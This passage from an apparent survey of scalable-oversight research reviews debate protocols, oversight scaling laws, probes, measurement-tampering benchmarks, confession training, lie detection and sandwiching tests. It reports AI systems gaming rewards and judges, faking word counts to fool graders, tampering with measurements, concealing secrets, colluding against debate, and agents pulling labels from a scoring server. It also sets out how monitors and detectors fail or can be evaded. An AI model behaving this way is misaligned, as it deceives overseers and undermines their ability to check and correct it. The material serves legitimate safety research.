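| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% | Claude Opus 4.5, 29% | 15.7 points |

The changes in the second and third rows could be due to chance. A large gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a benefit. Qwen3.5-35B was 13 points better than its judge but didn't help, while Qwen3.5-122B helped with a lead of only 9 points.

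Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two cases where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it. In the three cases where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and they did not reject noticeably more right ones.

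Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but a team can easily run the same test before using debates. The team gives the critic and the judge a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong, compares how well each classifies them, and reads some transcripts to see whether the judge verifies the critic's objections or just repeats them.

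These results may underestimate how much debate would help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) divided supervisors into those who began with mainstream beliefs and those who began with mistaken, skeptical ones. If debate helps people correct their mistakes but doesn't help weaker models do so, a weaker model is a poor substitute for a human judge who starts out wrong.

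### Training on the outcome of debates

None of these experiments trained the debating models on the judge's verdicts. During such training, debaters adapt to the judge, and exploiting a weakness in the judge that hardly mattered at first can become the easiest way to win.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. One copy of the stronger model, Alice, solved a competition math problem, and another, Bob, wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. In the comparison run, the judge scored Alice's solution without a critique. The team used the true answers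 only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became a worse and worse guide to the truth. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. At their best, the two methods were close:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
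| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the top and bottom rows, or 45%. This measure differs from the PGR used for weak-to-strong training, which starts from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The gain is small, and the stability matters more in practice because a team without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The team got this result only after limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. In earlier runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every round because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless something restrains it. But some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain, and those are likely to be common in hard-to-check cases.

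A still weaker judge failed sooner, but letting Alice reply to the critique compensated for this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than they were for the fixed models that Elasky and colleagues tested. The team also tried to train critics by using the true labels to reward them for persuading the judge. This worked but was slow, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy and hard to change.

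Other attempts have gone less well. In similar work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and others (2026) raised a model's accuracy in math, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton's team suspects that the problems were too easy, since the model could solve most of them before training. Gould and others (2026) simulated training by picking the best of several attempts. Adding a critique improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little. So far, the evidence that debate can withstand training comes mostly from one team and one subject, where each answer is a number that a judge could in principle work out.

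### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the charity example, Bob could locate the false total because he could add up the payments himself. Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that debates can fail when neither side can locate the error. In their experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many plausible steps. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

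Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. In fact it is the product of two primes, but it is too large for anyone to factor. Alice divides the possible divisors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and the judge doesn't understand it. Bob has to guess which claim is false, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If Bob guesses wrong, the claim he challenged holds up and Alice wins.

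Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so no one can catch her in a deliberate lie about one range. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument, because honest arguments about hard questions may be just as long.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). It changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller ones.
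2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict settles the bets.

Bob no longer needs to find the flaw. In the example, Bob can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. Alice doesn't know which range contains one, so no bet gives Alice a reliable profit. But across 1,000 such claims, Bob's estimates imply one expected error, which is enough to leave the main claim unproved.

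The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, but only under certain assumptions. The most important is stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in Bob's estimates. If a number really is prime, an honest Alice could not win by listing 1,000 ranges, because the conclusion would depend on the difference between 99.9% and 100%, and no human verdict is that precise. She would need an argument that survives small errors, such as one with several independent lines of support. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety have such arguments. The guarantee also requires that Bob be about as capable as Alice, that training bring both close to their best play, and that people judge the final simple claims correctly.

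### Whether oversight can keep up

Even a sound protocol may fail if the model is too far ahead of its overseers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how success depends on that gap. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who is d points stronger wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. At that gap, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. Success rates fell further as the overseen systems became stronger. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it would still fail about half the time, which is far too often for a decision that a team can make only once.

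Some critics doubt that better protocols can close this gap. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of alignment plans, and Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of an organization called Resolution. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superhuman AI, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

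Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that schemes that pit AIs against each other would stop working once the AIs could reason about each other's code well enough to cooperate. Two debaters might then agree not to expose each other's lies.

Training can reward a debater for breaking such an agreement and exposing the other only if a debater sometimes tries it. Two copies of a model that never try will never learn that doing so wins the round. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute paper that Irving co-wrote, accepts a condition of this kind. It holds that debate can supply the right training objective if three other things are in place: a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the second. The sketch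 thus sets out what researchers would have to establish, and the exploration guarantee bears most directly on Yudkowsky's objection.

Christiano, who helped invent debate, is less optimistic than its theory might suggest. In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that fixing the ways models game their rewards and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while progress accelerates. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, so those few generations could pass quickly.

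If AI systems are to do that research, people will have to judge it. Evidence for debate is weakest on this kind of fuzzy work, since nearly all the experiments used stories, code, puzzles or mathematics with known answers. Methods that work for only a few generations of models would still be valuable if they made this research trustworthy. It is more urgent to learn whether they can do that than whether they would work directly on a superintelligence.

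Critics are closer to everyday use than debate is. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had begun adding critics like the one that reviews ChatGPT's code to its labeling process. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no leading lab with a scalable oversight protocol in production, but they quote an OpenAI researcher who said staff now have little choice but to ask one model to read another's output. They also cite the creator of Claude Code, who lists automatic reviews among Anthropic's safeguards for AI-written code. Such a reviewer does a critic's job without an opponent, so nobody has an incentive to expose its mistakes. The people who rely on it therefore need to check its verdicts against a sample they have verified themselves.

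## Getting the model to report what it knows

With critics and debates, a person still gives the final verdict and may be unable to judge the argument. If the model already knows the answer, a team can try to get that knowledge without having to judge the answer. They can read it from the model's internal activity, or train the model to give an honest account of its own work.

### Training a probe on cases people can check

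The simplest tool for reading internal activity is a linear probe. The model processes a statement, and the team records its activations at one layer (one of the successive stages of its computation) as a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ( w · h + b )

where σ is the squeezing function from reward-model training. With only two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and b at zero, the total is 2 and the probability is about 88%. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. Training adjusts the weights until verified true statements get high probabilities and verified false ones get low probabilities, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The team then applies the probe to statements that nobody can check.

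On the training statements, the model usually gives the correct answer. The probe may therefore learn to predict the model's answer, which would make it useless whenever that answer is false.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose answers can differ from what they know. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answered correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and made a systematic mistake when it named "Bob". For example, when a Bob prompt asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the model answered yes if the city was east of Greenwich, so it said yes for Sydney and no for New York.

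In the hardest test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% of the gap when the questions were no harder than those in training.

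The model kept almost all of its knowledge when it answered for Bob. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions could recover the truth from the activations nearly as well as it could for Alice (0.862 against 0.867). The information the other probes missed was therefore in the activations, but training on easy questions with true answers had not found all of it.

The choice of layer matters too, because probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's false answer. Mallen and colleagues measured how far each layer's probe beat guessing on the easy questions, and used the earliest layer with a lead at least 95% as large as the best layer's. If guessing scores 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the best lead is 0.40, so the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. A team can apply this rule using only cases it can check.

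Results varied by subject. On science exam questions, the best type of probe recovered only 40% of the gap. It also did somewhat worse (69% instead of 76%) when the fine-tuning that created the quirks had changed all of a model's weights rather than only training a small add-on.

A probe can also warn of a false answer without supplying the right one. For each of Alice's easy questions, the team collected the probe scores from every layer into a list, x. It calculated the average list, μ, and a table Σ of how the scores normally vary together, then measured how unusual each new question was by

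√( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

With a single layer, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 5 gives a distance of 3. Without having seen any of Bob's questions, the best of these detectors distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But someone must still decide how large a distance should raise an alarm. A detector that has learned what is normal from easy questions may also flag honest answers to hard ones.

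### When the measurements themselves are faked

Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and the name in the prompt signals them. An AI that interferes with the evidence its overseers rely on is a harder problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying it.

One dataset represents the vault and the diamond in short Python programs. The vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one faked success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has rigged the other two measurements, so all three come out as they would if the diamond were still there.

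The training data for a detection method consists of 5,000 trusted programs, which are too simple for tampering to succeed, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are faked successes. The data includes the measurements for every program, but not which untrusted successes are real. The method is scored by its AUROC in distinguishing real successes from fakes.

In another dataset, the question is whether code that passes its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers might return twice the first number and still pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A third dataset contains stories in which an AI has a profit target and may fool the auditor instead of reaching it. In a fourth, more artificial dataset, the question is whether a text meets a certain condition when the only evidence is how another model rewrote it.

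One method looks for tampering that partly failed. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize such disagreements, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. It was the best method on the stories, but scored far below a probe trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than guessing, tending to rank faked successes above real ones. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none closed much of the gap on code.

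The method works only if tampering sometimes fails, because an AI that could always fake every measurement would leave no disagreements to train the probe on.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so a team has to know in advance what to look for. Tools that turn activations into text may reveal things nobody thought to look for. In December 2025 Anthropic presented activation oracles, language models trained to answer plain questions about their own activations. To train one, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, such as questions answered in the text the model has just read.

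Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, works as follows:

1. Record an activation, h, from the model under study.
2. Give h to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a short description of it.
3. Give only the description to another, shortened copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the original numbers.
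4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates, and train the reconstructor to make better ones.

The score for the reconstruction is

1 − avg ‖h − ĥ‖² / avg ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent that, the team first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text and later penalized drift in the verbalizer's writing.

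The descriptions helped the team find the causes of odd behavior. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Before any Russian appeared in the answer, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated replies.

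The team also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected the model's output. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description indicated that the model planned to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

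Many details in the descriptions are false. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions were correct about 64% of the time on general topics but only 24% of the time on specific quotes or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and put more trust in claims that recur at neighboring points in the text.

Nobody can directly check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, as they could check a claim about a text by rereading it. The researchers therefore checked whether such claims appeared when they should. The claims were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the team made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions follow the model's suspicions on average, though any single description could still be wrong. In a separate exercise, AI agents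 investigating a deliberately misaligned model found the root cause more often when they had these descriptions, even without access to the model's training data.

Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings from the audit by independent methods, such as inspecting the training data, and present the tool as a complement to existing ones. The Decoder reports that the tool takes a lot of computation and reads only one layer of a model at a time, and that Anthropic plans to make it a standard part of such audits.

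### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

A user who can't see a model's activations can still ask it what it did. But ordinary training rewards an answer for many qualities at once, so a model may get a higher reward for hiding a shortcut than for admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the other qualities.

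After answering, the model is asked to write a report, called a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

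In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to convince the grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that go unreported can be much higher. If a model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean it failed to report 22% of its violations.

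The confession's judge does not need to know whether the model followed its instructions. According to OpenAI, this is because telling the truth is usually easier than making up a consistent false story. The team tested this by training a model with a weak, easily fooled judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The answers got worse even as the judge rated them higher, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

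OpenAI calls this a proof of concept because the work used relatively little computation and data. GPT-5 Thinking also confessed fairly well before the training, and most of the remaining errors came from confusion about what the instructions meant. The training may have made its reports more thorough without making the model more honest.

Confessions reveal misbehavior but do not prevent it, so OpenAI treats them as one of several safeguards, along with monitoring the model's written reasoning.

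### Making dishonest models honest

OpenAI's tests put pressure on the model to misbehave, but not specifically to lie about it afterwards. Other researchers start with models that do lie. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes fine-tuning on short conversations about school-level facts. The model answers wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then says truthfully whether its answer was wrong. Models trained this way almost always revealed hidden objectives when later questioned, even when their instructions told them to keep the objective secret and gave them a decoy. Models without this training almost never did.

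Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that models trained this way make more factual mistakes on similar questions. The wrong answers in the training data may cause this side effect.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a broader comparison of methods for making models honest and detecting their lies. It covered 32 deliberately dishonest models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that simple methods worked best across the five test settings. General fine-tuning for honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. When asked separately, the models could also recognize their own lies, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

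Anthropic's researchers also tried reserving one section of the output for the truth, similar to a confession. Training models to be honest in that section worked no better than making the assistant more honest in general, and the models repeated the same lies there as elsewhere. So a separate section for honesty may not be enough if a model has learned to lie about a particular fact.

Other teams are trying to separate the model's honest reports more clearly from its usual answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the same internal states as the first. Introspection adapters, which Anthropic presented in April 2026, get a model to report behaviors it picked up during fine-tuning. They also worked on models that had been fine-tuned very differently.

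### Knowing when a model is lying

These results depend on whether the test models were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may have changed its belief, or may produce the sentence by reflex. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, saying what one believes, from accuracy, believing what is true. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest.

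Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of such models for *Did you lie?* and in most of them found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then built 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that the lack of clear examples of strategic deception is the main obstacle to developing lie detectors.

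In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to collect better examples. They asked a model a question in a neutral setting to establish its belief, then asked it again under pressure, such as while it played the public relations manager for a family in trouble. GPT-5, given full information about the truth, reviewed the cases where the two answers conflicted and changed about a quarter of the labels, which shows how hard it is to tell a lie from a confused answer.

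The team then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lies used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. More varied training data didn't help. A detector trained to spot false claims of inability in one task did well on deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve pretending to be unable. But training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play.

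One possible reason is that the model doesn't know why it gave an answer. In one test, earlier examples had taught the model that a star marked the right option. When the star then appeared next to a wrong option, the model chose that option and explained its choice by the content of the question, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that produced the explanation may have had no access to the star's effect. Honesty training can't make a model report information that it can't access when it writes the report.

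Probes have similar trouble with unfamiliar lies. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* tested five linear probes, and each got lies and truths backwards on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

Simply asking a large model whether it had lied worked better. Qwen3-235B recognized its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. But a lie detector can judge only what a model says, so it will miss facts the model leaves out.

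### Extracting a secret

A model can also refuse to say what it knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed a hidden instruction written in code. A third gave advice suited to a user of one gender, though its training data never explicitly stated the gender.

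A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret using various techniques. The simplest ones worked best. In one, the team wrote the opening of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, the team had the model write the user's next message, which worked because training had taught it to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. They worked less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word, but asking for it in another language helped.

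Reading the model's activations also improved the auditor's guesses, though by less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may not contain it. The techniques worked better on ordinary conversations, in which the model needed the secret to answer. A team that wants to read knowledge from activations should therefore record them while the model is doing work that depends on that knowledge.

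The auditor had a considerable advantage over a real investigator because it knew what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, it had only two options to choose between. The models had also learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, and knowledge built up over long training may be more spread out and harder to extract.

### Telling the truth from what a checker would believe

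In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answers, so a method that did well may have found either what the model believes or what a well-informed person would say. The quirky models can't show which, because although they separate the truth from the model's own output, Alice's correct answers are also the answers an expert would give. A probe that tracked expert opinion would score as well as one that tracked the truth, and would fail only on questions that experts get wrong.

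The tampering datasets come closer to the right test, because the measurements stand for what an overseer sees and the researchers know what really happened. Results on these datasets were much less consistent. They were worst on the stories, where probes trained on easy cases scored fake successes higher than real ones, as we would expect if the probes had learned something closer to how convincing a success looks.

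Descriptions of activations have an advantage here because they can contain more than one answer. If a model represents both that the diamond is gone and that viewers will think it is safe, a description may need both facts to allow an accurate reconstruction of the activations. The reader must still work out which of them is the model's own view. Because many details in these descriptions are false, a reader may also dismiss a true but surprising claim as another invention.

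In the experiment with the weak judge, the model admitted failures that had fooled the judge, which is some evidence that confessions can reveal more than the checker would have noticed. But an admission is often easy to confirm. Once the model says that a sentence doesn't have 12 words, anyone can count them. In the discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic points out that a confession of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the answer itself. A model could therefore do well in training by admitting whatever a careful checker might find and declaring the rest fine, which is how a human simulator would confess. The critic still expects confessions to help with early advanced systems, especially against blatant cheating, because those systems will be bad at predicting which lies they can get away with.

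A team can already use both routes to decide what to investigate. An admission or an alarm gives an expert something specific to check, but the absence of one should not count as verification. The team should also keep some detectors out of training. *Avoiding AI Deception* describes experiments in which training with a lie detector could make a model either honest or better at evading the detector.

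Mallen and colleagues note that even an inaccurate probe can help if its mistakes differ from those of the people it assists. Suppose experts are wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a probe is wrong 20% of the time, independently of them. The two will disagree on about 26 questions, including about eight of the experts' ten mistakes. A probe that has learned to predict the experts' opinions may look more accurate, at 90%, but it will never disagree with them, so it will expose none of their mistakes.

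## Testing a method when no one can check the answers

A team that has trained a model with any of these methods can't measure its accuracy on hard-to-check cases, because nobody has the correct answers to compare with the model's. Better results on cases that people can check are only indirect evidence, since a human simulator could produce them too. The standard substitute is to experiment on questions whose answers somebody knows, and to withhold those answers from the people who supervise the model.

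### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model sits between two groups of people, one that knows less about the task than the model and one that knows enough to mark its answers. A medical version would have four steps:

1. The researchers choose questions that specialist doctors can answer reliably and people without medical training can't.
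2. People without medical training supervise the model with the method under test, such as debate or AI critics. They may use any help except the specialists'.
3. They continue until they are satisfied with the model's answers.
4. The specialists mark the answers.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in 2022, using the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests instead of the specialists. One test covered many academic subjects, and the other asked about long stories under a time limit. Participants could question an unreliable language model before they answered. They did substantially better with the model than without it, and better than the model did alone. The experiment didn't train the model on the participants' answers, so it couldn't show whether a model would learn to exploit their mistakes.

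The score of people working with a model should be compared with both the people's score alone and the model's score alone. Suppose people score 55% alone, the model scores 70%, and together they score 66%. Working with the model raised the people's score by 11 points, but they would have scored 70% by accepting all its answers.

It also helps to score the model separately on the questions that the non-experts got wrong. Suppose they got 30 of 100 questions wrong and the trained model is right on 80. It might be right on all 70 questions they got right and only 10 of the 30 they got wrong, which would suggest that it has mostly learned their opinions. Or it might be right on 56 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, which it could not achieve by copying their opinions.

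### How the substitute differs from the real case

Sandwiching is probably the best test available before a method goes into use, but it is easier than the real task in several ways:

- The model may have read the experts' answers in pretraining, which can't happen with knowledge that no person has.
- The answer key records what experts believe, so a model that simulates experts gets full marks.
- The researchers see the scores, and can use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. The agents in Anthropic's automated study even extracted correct labels from the scoring server.
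- The non-experts' mistakes are ones that somebody can already explain. A mistake shared by a whole field might be harder to overcome.
- A model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Researchers can build models that hide what they know, as with the quirky models, but these may hide it in simpler ways than a model would on its own.

Benchmark data is also unusually tidy. Most benchmarks have about as many true examples as false ones, every question has an answer, and truth is often the most obvious difference between the examples. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published stress tests that removed these advantages one at a time.

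### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues gave each method unlabeled examples of a hard task, labeled examples of a much easier one, or both. The methods had no information about misleading features, the proportion of true examples, or which questions had answers. The researchers used the correct labels only for scoring and for a few comparison methods that showed what was possible with those labels.

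| Data | What the method should identify | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of solutions to school math problems | The correct solution | A professor agrees with one solution, or one has extra punctuation or an unusual tense |
| Political statements from a fact-checking site | Whether each is accurate | Political leaning is more prominent |
| Comments from a news site | A named quality, such as sexual explicitness | Another quality, such as toxicity, is more prominent |
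| Sequences of ten computer commands | Attempts to run malware | Half, 99% or all of the training examples are safe |
| Single solutions to school math problems | Correct solutions | The share of correct training examples varies from none to all |
| Math solutions mixed with political opinions | Which solutions are correct, with little confidence about the opinions | The opinions have no correct answer |

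The first three rows test cases where something is more prominent to the model than truth, the next two use unbalanced training data, and the last includes questions that nobody can settle.

The methods included simple prompting, bootstrapping and several kinds of probe, such as contrast-consistent search. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. All the methods used Llama 3.1 base models and judged each claim without written reasoning. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version, but the mixed math and politics test used the 70-billion version, and the command test used both.

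### Truth against more prominent features

In the math test, the prompt might include the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number that matched one of the two solutions. The researchers chose that solution at random, so the professor's opinion was useless as evidence. Most methods still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the prompt had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when the tense was changed.

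Canavan and colleagues think the professor had the largest effect because agreement with a person is more salient to the model than grammar. If so, the most damaging features are also the most realistic, since real data is full of opinions from customers, managers and experts. A method that follows those opinions is a kind of human simulator.

The political statements showed that instructions in the prompt may not help. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was accurate, the labels still matched political leaning better for every method except combinations of probes that used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most. In the news comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every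 method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

A team could easily miss this failure. If it asked about toxicity first and checked the results, the method would look reliable, and the later explicitness labels from the same method would look just as orderly.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Most of the commands an AI agent runs are harmless, so a team that wants to detect malicious ones may have very few examples of them. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above an AUROC of 0.75 on the command test. The imbalance couldn't affect that probe because its training didn't include the command examples. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one, below the 0.75 that contrast-consistent search had reached with the smaller model on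 balanced data.

The command data is also flawed because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the commands in the malicious ones. A detector trained on this data could partly learn to recognize the weaker model's commands, which would raise its score without making it better at finding malware.

In the math data, imbalance did not always hurt contrast-consistent search. The method did clearly worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well or better when every one was wrong. The second result surprised the researchers, because if every solution is wrong, subtracting the average activation for each answer word should also remove the difference between true and false.

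For questions without answers, the researchers measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math problems. If G is the set of scores on math and P the set on political opinions, the measure is

½ Var(G) / [ ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)² ]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If the scores for both kinds of question have a variance of 4 and the same mean, the result is 2 / (2 + 2) = 50%, so the method is as confident about opinions as about arithmetic. If the opinions all score near the middle, with a variance of 0.5, it is 2 / (2 + 0.25), or about 89%.

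No method that lacked correct labels for these tasks reached 60%, although some separated right from wrong math solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Ranking answers well on answerable questions therefore didn't mean that a method could recognize unanswerable ones. The mixture was artificial, however, and some methods sorted examples by their source dataset.

### Attempted fixes and silent failure

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a probe on both labeled easy examples and unlabeled hard ones, hoping the easy labels would rule out misleading features. Second, they combined up to 256 probes, in case some of them tracked truth when the most prominent feature was something else. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

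The researchers also used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scores meant "true" and which layer's activations to read. A real team would not have those labels, so the results may overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

The study did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, including the confidence loss. Those methods might do better, though they also depend partly on what is prominent to the student. It also did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Its results are strong evidence against assuming that success on a tidy benchmark will carry over, but weaker evidence about how often any particular method would fail in practice.

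Canavan and colleagues worry most about a failure that nobody notices. Suppose a team uses an unsupervised probe to find AI agents that break the law in ways people would miss. If the probe has instead learned to flag an unusual writing style, it will still produce a ranked list of suspects, and careful lawbreakers will be near the bottom. People can't check the cases it gets wrong, so no one discovers the errors until serious harm occurs. The stress tests can expose some weaknesses in advance, but a method that passes all of them could still fail because of some other feature of the real data.

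### Disagreement between models

One warning sign that needs no labels is that a second model finds an answer surprising. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a question and one model's answer to another model, called the verifier, and calculate

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the question, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability that the verifier assigns to each token given everything before it. If an answer has two tokens and the verifier assigns each a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2. If it assigns the second only 0.02, the surprise is 10. In one example, a model answered confidently that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but the verifier assigned "1942" a low probability because the right year is 1941.

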